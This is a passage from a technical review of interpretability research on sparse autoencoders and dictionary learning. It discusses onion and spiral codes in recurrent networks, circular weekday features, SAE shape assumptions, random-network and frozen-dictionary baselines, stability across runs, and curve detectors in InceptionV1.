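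A threshold at 0.78 gives the first token. The third token alternates at every step along the line, so no threshold along any direction can separate the sequences that end in a from those that end in b. A decoder can still recover all three tokens, but it has to do so in order. For aba, the first coordinate is larger, so the first token is a. Subtracting a at scale 1 leaves (0.16, 0.4), so the second token is b. Subtracting b at scale 0.4 leaves (0.16, 0), so the third is a. This works as long as each scale is larger than all the later ones combined, which requires a ratio below one half.

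The state in this example is still a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token in each position, but the readout is nonlinear. In terms of the earlier distinction, the features are linearly represented in a loose sense but not linearly accessible. The example contradicts the idea that each feature has its own direction, because "a in first place" and "a in third place" share one.

A dictionary's atoms all have length one, so both features would become the same atom, and the code for aba would list a at strength 1.16 and b at 0.4. A researcher who looked only at which atoms were active would learn which tokens occurred but not where. The step-by-step SAE from Costa and colleagues resembles the peeling procedure, but it wouldn't solve this problem because it subtracts as much of the chosen atom as it can. It would remove all 1.16 of a at once, including the part that marks third place. The GRU's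 decoder succeeds because it has learned the scales.

### Recurrence, size or the task

In a control that separates some of the possible causes, Csordás and colleagues trained the same GRUs on the same task but gave them blank tokens during output instead of their own previous answers. At size 64, the network still solved the task, and a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences, up from 1%. Swaps of token pairs succeeded 95% of the time. At size 128, even single-token swaps worked perfectly.

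Recurrence alone therefore doesn't produce onion codes, and 64 dimensions are enough for a mostly linear solution. Feedback makes the onion code usable because the network can subtract each token once that output is fed back. Small size probably makes the onion code advantageous, since a linear code has to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 combinations of token and position, while an onion code needs only 30 directions at nine scales. By the √(k/d) estimate, the other eight tokens in a full sequence would cause interference of about 0.35 at 64 dimensions and 0.13 at 512. At 48 dimensions, the network without feedback did noticeably worse on the task, while the one with feedback still reached 95%.

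The task also matters. An onion code suits a memory that the network reads in a fixed order, but Csordás and colleagues point out that it can't provide access to arbitrary positions. They suspected that transformers and state-space models could learn similar codes but did not test this.

The main follow-up, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026), used a different recurrent network and more natural data. The network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with 128 units that repeats English words, given as sequences of phonemes. The change each phoneme made to the network's state shrank with position, as the onion account predicts, but its direction also turned. The same phoneme changed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in almost perpendicular directions at distant ones.

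Momeni and colleagues proposed a "spiral" code, in which the direction rotates by a fixed angle per position while the magnitude decays. When they edited real words into pseudowords, the spiral edit succeeded 72% of the time and the onion edit 63%, while swapping separate subspaces for each position never succeeded. Adding the rotation to a purely decaying scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the original onion formula, which has an extra linear term, lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%. Spiral edits succeeded 87% of the time after they excluded pseudowords with phoneme triples that never occur in the training words.

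The result supports Csordás and colleagues' claim about magnitude, but it weakens the claim that a token keeps the same direction at every position. If the direction rotated by 90 degrees between neighbouring positions, the representation would be close to the separate subspaces of the large GRUs. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the angle grows with capacity, but they studied only one network.

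*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) puts these codes in a wider frame. It approximates a network's encoding of a list by

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where f is a vector for an item, r is a vector for its position, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. McCoy and colleagues put this approximation in place of the encoding and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right output. It largely did, for fully connected networks, GRUs and transformers alike.

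A sum of item-position products therefore seems to be a general solution to tasks of this kind. A linear readout can recover the item at a given position exactly if the position vectors are linearly independent, but not in an ideal onion code, where they differ only in length. In either case, an ordinary dictionary misses the product structure because it needs a separate atom for every combination of item and position. In language models, McCoy and colleagues' approximation also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. This suggests that the models reuse the parts instead of storing each combination separately.

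Researchers can use number tokens to test models trained on ordinary text, because the last digit of each number is known in advance. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and looked at their embeddings (input vectors) for the numbers 0 to 999. Every model's embeddings had strong periodic patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10. They also trained linear probes to predict the last digit, scored so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100. The transformer scored 85, and Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model with linear attention, scored 78. Mamba-2 scored about the same as Gated DeltaNet, but an LSTM scored at chance.

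The LSTM's periodic pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but variation among numbers with the same last digit obscured it. Adding residual connections, which give a network a residual stream, made the digits linearly readable. The difference here therefore came from a component that LSTMs usually lack but that transformers and modern recurrent models share. The finding concerns embeddings rather than recurrent states, and how far it applies to large recurrent language models would need to be tested directly.

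### Circles in transformers

Some features in transformers don't fit on a single direction either. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines when a feature truly needs more than one dimension. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or parts that are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude vary independently, and dog breeds never occur together. A circle can't be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate restricts the other.

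To find such features, they grouped SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century formed circles. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, out of 1,000 groups on a measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They moved the model's representation of the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced everything else in that activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only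 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a circle can exist without supporting this calculation.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, which also arranges months in a circle, doesn't add by moving around it. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for other sums, then converts 14 to February. The earlier interventions are compatible with this because they changed the starting day or month, and any method of addition would then give a different answer.

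It is also unclear whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifted the representation towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found it was at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

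Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between the days' directions either. The representation stayed close to one day's direction and moved inwards as the prompt became less certain. Steering at an early layer also had little effect on the output near each day but changed it rapidly between days. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the days as seven spokes.

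If they are right, this example is less of a problem for sparse dictionary learning than it first seemed. Seven directions, with length representing confidence, are close to what the linear representation hypothesis describes, and seven atoms could represent them. The atoms would overlap heavily (evenly spaced neighbours have a cosine of 0.62), but the interference would be small because a token names only one day. But weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous concepts such as colour behave the same way.

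### What shape an SAE expects

An SAE can miss a feature even when the network represents it clearly. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each type of SAE works best for concepts of a particular shape. In a ReLU SAE, an atom is active when w · x + b > 0, which means that x lies on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, a variant that sets values below a learned threshold to zero, also has a flat boundary. Both types therefore need concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations, which suits concepts that differ in angle and have about the same number of dimensions.

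Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. The first dataset had clusters of points in a plane at different distances from the centre. A straight line could separate each outer cluster from the rest, but not the inner ones. They scored atoms by F1, which is 1 only if an atom is active on every point of a concept and on nothing else. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on an outer cluster but never above 0.5 on an inner one. The TopK SAE had mediocre scores on both.

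In the second dataset, five concepts each occupied between 6 and 126 of the 128 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions that concept occupied, so no small k worked for all five. The other types used more atoms for concepts with more dimensions.

They also designed an SAE, called SpaDE, for both situations. Each of its atoms has a location in activation space and responds to nearby points, and the number of active atoms can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, each part of speech had a SpaDE atom that matched it perfectly, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower.

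SpaDE was designed for the properties this data was built around, so its success is not surprising. The failures of the standard types are more informative, because the concepts were simple and their location was known exactly. Hindupur and colleagues cite onion codes as one reason to expect concepts that differ in magnitude, but their experiments cover only concepts that exclude one another. In an onion code, all positions are filled at once, so the natural clusters would be whole sequences, and it is not clear that SpaDE would separate the tokens. Other shapes are possible, such as the convex regions that researchers have proposed for the image transformer DINOv2.

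### Curved concepts spread over many atoms

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a dictionary can represent a concept that varies along a smooth curve or surface (a manifold). In "capture", a small fixed group of atoms spans the whole shape, and their strengths give the position on it. In "shattering", each atom covers one patch and is inactive elsewhere. In "dilution", which lies between the two, many atoms overlap and are partly redundant.

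They prove that an idealised decoder achieves capture for a shape in k dimensions if reconstruction is good, some k atoms span those dimensions, and coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). For a flat circle (k = 2), the limit is 1/3. But an SAE whose strengths can't be negative needs at least three atoms to cover a circle centred on zero. Their coherence is at least 0.5, as with the three features in a plane, so the guarantee doesn't apply to this simple case.

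Bhalla and colleagues then built data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on sums of a few shapes. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active atoms. With fewer, they shattered the shapes, and with many more, they diluted them. The same shape can therefore look like a compact group or a scattered collection of detectors, depending on how many active atoms the researcher chooses.

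Five types of SAE, trained on activations from Llama-3.1-8B with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, showed dilution, meaning that reconstructing a shape well took many more atoms than the shape had dimensions. Among the atoms that represented calendar years, some responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others responded to the decade. Each atom looks interpretable, but none shows that years form a single ordered sequence.

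Recovering the whole shape requires finding which atoms belong together. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model that estimates whether each pair of atoms is active together more or less often than expected from the activity of the other atoms. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes. In Llama, the method found the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error in scientific text.

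Similarity of direction was a much poorer guide than joint activity to which atoms belong together. In a comparison of three atoms each for days, colours and temperature, patterns of joint activity clearly separated the three concepts, but similarity of direction did not. The comparison is small, but it is relevant to the earlier search for circles, which grouped atoms by direction. Engels and colleagues listed a weak grouping method as one possible reason they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features.

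## Tests with untrained networks, random dictionaries and repeated runs

Hindupur et al. and Bhalla et al. could see where SAEs failed because they had built the data themselves. Researchers usually judge an SAE trained on a large network by how well it reconstructs activations and whether its atoms are readable, meaning that a person or a language model can describe what activates them. Most of the evidence from outside language models relies on these measures, so it needs null baselines, such as scores from untrained networks.

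### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. One version was the model before training. For another, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. A third kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. As a control, they ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

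They scored 100 atoms from each SAE by automated interpretability. A language model described each atom from examples, as in Chiaburu and colleagues' test of image atoms. In this test, the model then used the description to judge whether marks in a passage showed where the atom was active. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and randomised models.

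The gap was wider in the smallest models, where randomised versions scored lower. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores differed clearly between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries have more specific atoms, which are easier to describe. But dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, because SAEs with two atoms per dimension, instead of the usual 64, had similar interpretability scores on Pythia-1B.

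Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models in the entropy of each atom's activation across the vocabulary. This entropy is zero if the atom responds to a single token and rises as it responds to more. It increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones, where typical atoms responded to one word, such as "trainers", "small" or "tasks". Only the trained models had atoms that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

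The SAEs on random networks were therefore finding real structure in the activations. An atom for the word "small" correctly describes part of that structure, but the network did not have to learn anything to produce it. The same could happen with the amino acids in a protein model or the pieces in a board-game model, which also have fixed vectors at the input.

### Where the structure comes from

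Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for the sparse structure in random networks. It may come from the data. If an input has the form x = Dz + noise, with a sparse code z, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise).

If an input has a sparse code in a dictionary D, multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives an output with the same sparse code in the dictionary WD. Text is very sparse in this sense, because only one token out of tens of thousands occurs at each position, and a random network can preserve this sparsity.

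Alternatively, the random network may make activations look sparser. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at once, and compared it with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs needed a much less sparse code to reconstruct the noise equally well. Most of that difference disappeared after both datasets passed through a random two-layer network, so random layers can make structureless input look somewhat sparse.

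Heap and colleagues do not settle which explanation matters more in transformers. Their noise control suggests that the data matters more, at least for interpretable atoms. When they kept all the trained layers and removed only the fixed link between tokens and vectors, interpretability fell to chance and reconstruction was often far worse.

The SAE's own training objective could also be the source. Testing this requires keeping the trained network and randomising the dictionary.

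### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active atoms. When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active atoms per batch instead of per input, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) did about as badly.

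In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

This test was demanding because the typical interference, estimated as √(k/d), is 0.45, compared with 0.26 for 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the paper's main language model. The near-perfect result for TopK shows that the equally common features were still recoverable.

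Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the atoms kept their random starting directions, and only the encoder and offsets were trained. In the frozen-encoder version, the directions that determine when each atom responds stayed random, while the atoms and activation thresholds were trained. In the soft-frozen version, the atoms could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

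The soft-frozen version came close to the fully trained SAE on every measure. It explained 79% of the variance with JumpReLU, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAE, and its interpretability score with BatchTopK was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It matched or exceeded the fully trained SAE on causal editing, which tests whether transferring atom strengths from one input to another can change one fact (such as which country Paris is in) while leaving others alone (such as which language people speak there).

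The fully frozen versions fell further behind, explaining only 58% (decoder) and 60% (encoder) of the variance. On causal editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63, while the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. The frozen versions did better on sparse probing, which measures how well the single most relevant atom identifies a concept such as a profession or a programming language. The frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

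Interpretability and probing depend only on when an atom is active, which the encoder determines, so freezing the atoms' directions hardly affects them. Causal editing also uses the directions, so freezing them reduces its performance more. For probing, the result with a frozen encoder is more worrying. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of atoms, some will track almost any concept by chance.

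The soft-frozen version is also much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, almost 30 times the typical overlap of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The version's good scores show that atoms can stay fairly near their starting points and still perform well, but not that learning is unnecessary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict against SAEs.

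### Tests that trained dictionaries pass

Other tests show a clearer effect of training. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on chess games, where SAE features can be checked exactly against the position on the board. SAEs recovered much more of the board from the trained transformer than from one with random weights. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily sparse in the input. A random network may therefore have less sparse structure to carry over from its input.

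Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few atoms could control how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". An SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones. Shi and colleagues note that the frozen versions also fell 3% to 8% behind on probing when the probe could use five atoms instead of one. Trained atoms may therefore work better in combination even when the best single trained atom is no better than the best frozen one.

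Some of the scores are also unreliable measures of whether a dictionary has found the true features. In an audit by Chanin, which Shi and colleagues summarise, single-atom probing was more than 99% accurate for dictionaries whose average cosine with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On a score for removing spurious correlations, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries ranked above an ideal one, which contained a quarter of the true directions and their exact strengths. If a score can't distinguish correct features from incorrect ones, a tie between a trained and a random dictionary is weak evidence about the quality of either.

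*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares learned and random atoms on artificial data with known features. It uses each dictionary as the starting point for a slower method that alternates between improving the codes and improving the atoms. The correlation with the true features was already 0.87 when the method started from a TopK SAE's atoms, compared with 0.30 when it started from random atoms. The random start needed about 50 rounds to catch up. So the SAE had learned a good deal about the features, but the slower method reached the same solution without it.

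In trained language models, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE atoms scored higher on probing and interpretability than single units, principal components or coordinates of the residual stream. But for detecting a concept from labelled examples, ordinary logistic regression did better on average than a probe on SAE atoms. That is a reason to use other tools for detection, but it doesn't show whether the atoms match the network's features.

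### Different runs, different atoms

If a dictionary describes a network, training the SAE again from a different random start should give roughly the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the atoms of two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 atoms on a layer of Pythia-160M and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B.

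Some atoms that did not reappear in other runs had accurate descriptions, so a single run probably misses some interpretable features. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's atoms still had no counterpart in any other run. Larger dictionaries and more active atoms reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it.

Two dictionaries can also be equally useful without sharing atoms. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov et al., 2024) gives the example of a direction for a name that is a single atom in one dictionary but only a sum of several atoms in another. Both dictionaries allow simple edits, even though no individual atom in the second points in that direction.

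*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on a larger scale, using 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order. About half the atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. The unstable atoms activated less often and more often tracked fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them harmed reconstruction and text prediction less than removing a quarter as many stable atoms.

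The subspaces spanned by the unstable atoms reappeared across runs, although the atoms did not. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs reliably recovered the other 80, but each atom in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because different runs divided up the plane differently. One would expect the same for circles and other multidimensional features, which have no single correct set of atoms.

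The type of SAE matters as well. On the same layer, with similar numbers of active atoms, Gerasimov and colleagues found:

| SAE type | Active atoms | Variance explained | Atoms in at least 95% of other runs | Atoms in 5% or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The more stable SAE types reconstructed the activations less well. SAE types differed in stability even on the same network and data, so a difference in stability between two network architectures means little unless the SAEs are of the same type and have similar settings. With ten times the training data, about 8% of TopK atoms were still unstable.

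An SAE can score well on benchmarks even if its atoms would change with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction and probing were already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, but only 2% of atoms closely matched those of the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

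### Which atoms recur

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability visible in a single run. They trained three TopK SAEs at each of several sparsity levels on Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions. The share of the dictionary that recurred in all three runs was 64% with 64 active atoms, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256 active atoms, most of the dictionary was almost never active, and only 16% of the remaining atoms were stable.

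The best single predictor of an atom's stability was crowding, its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In 82% of cases, a randomly chosen stable atom was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated atoms to recur more often, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose different directions.

Lim and colleagues tested whether crowding predicts matches only because crowded atoms are more likely to have something nearby in the other dictionary. They rotated that dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any real correspondence. After the rotation, crowding predicted matches no better than chance. Stable atoms were also active on the same tokens as their counterparts, with a typical correlation of 0.90.

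This means that the most reproducible atoms also overlap most with others, so they fit the assumption of near-orthogonality least well. Forcing atoms apart could therefore make a dictionary fit the assumption better while disturbing its most reproducible atoms. The result comes from small language models and TopK SAEs, so it would need testing in other architectures.

An untrained network is also a useful baseline for stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable atoms fell sharply, even though interpretability scores could still be high. This may be partly because the dictionary had only 16,384 atoms for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each run could settle on a different subset of tokens. A larger dictionary might therefore be more stable on a random network.

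Agreement between runs can also be an artefact. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report that archetypal SAEs, designed for large vision models, appeared stable because the runs shared a starting point, not because of the SAEs' design. Their own method fixes the dot product of each atom's encoder and decoder directions at 1. This made TopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B more similar across runs and improved reconstruction, so some instability comes from what the SAE leaves unconstrained rather than from the network.

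### The same controls outside language models

The most direct evidence from vision comes from *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026). Li trained an SAE five times in each of three settings on the image transformers DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed an atom's contribution from one layer, separately removed the contribution of its closest match in another run, and compared the resulting changes in the network's final output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

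| Setting | Atoms in dictionary | Active atoms per patch | Matched pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random atoms, or when Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs. SAEs trained on noise with the same covariance as the activations produced one passing pair out of more than 5,000. The trained SAEs explained more variance than those with random atoms and used fewer active atoms.

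The zero for random atoms is weak evidence because these pairs had almost no chance of falling within the tolerance. By Li's formula for the effect at the edited layer, a pair can be within the tolerance there only if the two directions have a cosine of at least 0.87. Among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given atom typically has a cosine of about 0.13. It is more informative that many learned atoms in image transformers have counterparts with nearly the same effect, and that the share varies so much. The share was lowest where the SAE was least sparse. The layer 6 dictionary has 552 active atoms in 768 dimensions, so it hardly tests whether features are sparse.

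Similar directions alone were not enough to establish a match. In the layer 6 setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed to match. All these controls changed the dictionary but kept the trained image network, so they don't show what an SAE would find in an untrained network.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses an SAE's atoms to correct how a driving planner scores its possible routes, which reduced the average position error over five seconds by 3.44%. An encoder of the same size, trained from random weights directly on the correction task, reduced it by 2.86%. Most of the benefit was therefore available without an SAE, but the SAE did slightly better even though it was never trained on the task.

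Outside ordinary text, the chess result is the strongest untrained-network control in this section, but the chess transformer learned from game records rather than by playing for reward. The section on protein and genome models covers untrained protein models.

### A standard for the later evidence

A learned dictionary should do better than the network's single units, an SAE trained with the same settings on an untrained copy of the network, and a dictionary of fully frozen random atoms with the same number of active atoms. The comparison with the untrained copy needs a measure on which features can't score well just by identifying input tokens, such as agreement with an answer key.

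The next test is to intervene on the atoms, and the choice of comparison matters here too. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which studies attempts to suppress personal information in language models, notes that a random direction is almost perpendicular to the directions activations normally take. Such a direction might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the feature. The paper therefore also substitutes 20 other active atoms from the same dictionary, at the same positions and with the same strength. If those have the same effect, the result isn't specific to the chosen atom.

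## Single channels against dictionary features in convolutional image networks

Convolutional image networks are useful for comparing a dictionary with a network's own units, because researchers could interpret many of their channels before anyone trained an SAE on them. The dictionary adds little if single channels capture the same features just as well. But if an atom captures a feature that no single channel captures, the network must be spreading that feature over several channels, as superposition predicts.

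Finding that dictionary features explain a network better than single channels doesn't prove superposition. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* compares units in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, with principal components of the same activations. The most important components gave more complete and interpretable explanations than the most important units. But principal components are perpendicular and can't outnumber the dimensions, so their advantage could come only from features being rotated relative to the units, as in Shi and colleagues' two-feature example.

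### One position at a time

A convolutional layer produces a grid of vectors. In mixed3b, an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, the grid has 28 by 28 positions and 480 channels, so one image gives 784 vectors of 480 numbers each. An SAE decomposes each vector separately. It uses the same dictionary at every position, just as the layer uses the same filters, so a curve activates the same atom in the corner of an image as in the middle.

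A dictionary that decomposes the vector at each position separately leaves out spatial arrangement. Suppose a layer represents a face by one vector where the eyes are and another where the mouth is. The dictionary can have an atom for each part, but not for their arrangement. A dictionary for a later layer can have such an atom if that layer represents the arrangement at a single position.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled only ten positions per image for the training data, which saves computing time. The sampling favoured positions with large activations, since most positions show background and produce small ones, so the share of samples on which an atom is active doesn't measure how sparse the feature is across whole images.

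### The missing curve detectors

Gorton's paper was an early test of SAEs on a convolutional network, and it studied the best-understood units available. Earlier researchers had found a family of channels in mixed3b that respond to curves, each most strongly at a particular orientation. Some orientations had no matching channel.

InceptionV1 runs filters of several sizes side by side in separate branches, and the curve channels are concentrated in the branch with 5×5 filters. Gorton trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on that branch, with eight atoms per channel, and trained others on four earlier layers. To measure curve tuning, Gorton showed the network artificial images of curves with many orientations and radii, and recorded each channel's and atom's response in standard deviations, to show how unusual it was compared with ordinary activations. A tuning curve plots response against orientation,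 and its peak is the preferred orientation.

Some atoms closely matched the known curve channels. Others had their peaks in the gaps.

The SAEs also split several channels that each respond to more than one feature. One channel in an earlier layer, which previous researchers could not categorise, separated into atoms for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and striped textures. A channel for boundaries with fur on one side separated into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

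The most closely examined case was a "double curve" channel, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. It separated mainly into two single-curve atoms and one double-curve atom. Gorton suspected that the double-curve atom was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. The maximum activation of the double-curve atom fell, while those of the single-curve atoms rose. The rise is informative because a stronger L1 penalty would normally lower every atom's activation. But the results also show that whether there appeared to be a double-curve feature depended on the L1 penalty Gorton chose.

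One possible explanation for the atoms in the gaps is that they combine neighbouring curve channels. Curve orientation varies continuously, and neighbouring channels have overlapping tuning curves. Two bell-shaped curves of equal height and width add up to a single peak halfway between them if their own peaks are no more than two standard deviations apart. An atom that weights two neighbouring channels equally could therefore respond most to the orientation in between. In that case, the known channels together already represented the "missing" orientation, and the SAE divided one continuous variable among more atoms, as with the shattered shapes that Bhalla and colleagues describe.

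The other explanation is that a gap atom also draws on channels that mainly represent something else, which would be much better evidence for superposition. Gorton gives one example atom per layer and finds that the channels most involved in it are either polysemantic or only vaguely related to it. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for the new curve atoms, so either explanation could apply to them. Gorton presents the results as examples rather than a systematic comparison, and did not train an SAE on an untrained InceptionV1.

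### Features that cross branches

Many atoms in an SAE trained on all of mixed3b were spread across branches, so an SAE for a single branch misses part of what the layer represents. Gorton had trained on single branches partly on the assumption, often wrong, that the network would keep each feature in the branch whose filter size suits it best. The most specialised atoms in the full-layer SAE had about 80% of their weight in the 5×5 branch, and these were disproportionately curve detectors.

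*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) continued with the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. Bozoukov trained TopK SAEs on whole layers, with 32 active atoms and 16 atoms per channel, using the ten positions with the largest activations in each image. In the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, many atoms responded to animals in a particular pose or part of the picture. In the next two layers, they responded more to body parts and particular kinds of dog. Colour atoms in mixed4d drew mainly on a branch with 1×1 filters, which take input from only one position in the layer below and so can't detect shapes by themselves.

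The claim of specialisation needs a baseline, because an atom spread evenly over all channels would also have some of its weight in the 5×5 branch. If the reported shares compare the length of the atom's 5×5 part with its total length, the baseline is the square root of the branch's share of channels:

| Layer | Channels in 5×5 branch | Share for an evenly spread atom | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
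| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | 45% | About 80% for the most specialised atoms |
| mixed4c | 64 of 512 | 35% | About 40% for an atom for animals low in the picture |
| mixed4d | 64 of 528 | 35% | 40–60% for atoms for animal parts |

On this reading, the curve detectors are clearly specialised, while the mixed4c example hardly differs from an even spread. If the shares are calculated from squared lengths instead, the baselines are only 20%, 13% and 12%, and all three examples are specialised. Either way, the atoms in these later layers combine channels from several branches, so no single channel would show the same feature. As with AlexNet, rotated features could explain this without superposition.

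### Human judgements and edited images

Both InceptionV1 papers rely on the researcher's own interpretation of images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which several hundred people judged what units and dictionary features in convolutional networks responded to. People found the dictionary features easier to interpret, especially in deeper layers. This supports using dictionaries to explain such networks to people, but it doesn't show whether the networks have more features than channels. An atom, like a principal component, can be easier to recognise than a channel even if they don't.

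Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a model that generates images from text. They found that editing dictionary atoms changed the image in interpretable ways. Atoms in one block of the network mainly affected composition, those in another added local details, and those in a third affected colour, lighting and style.

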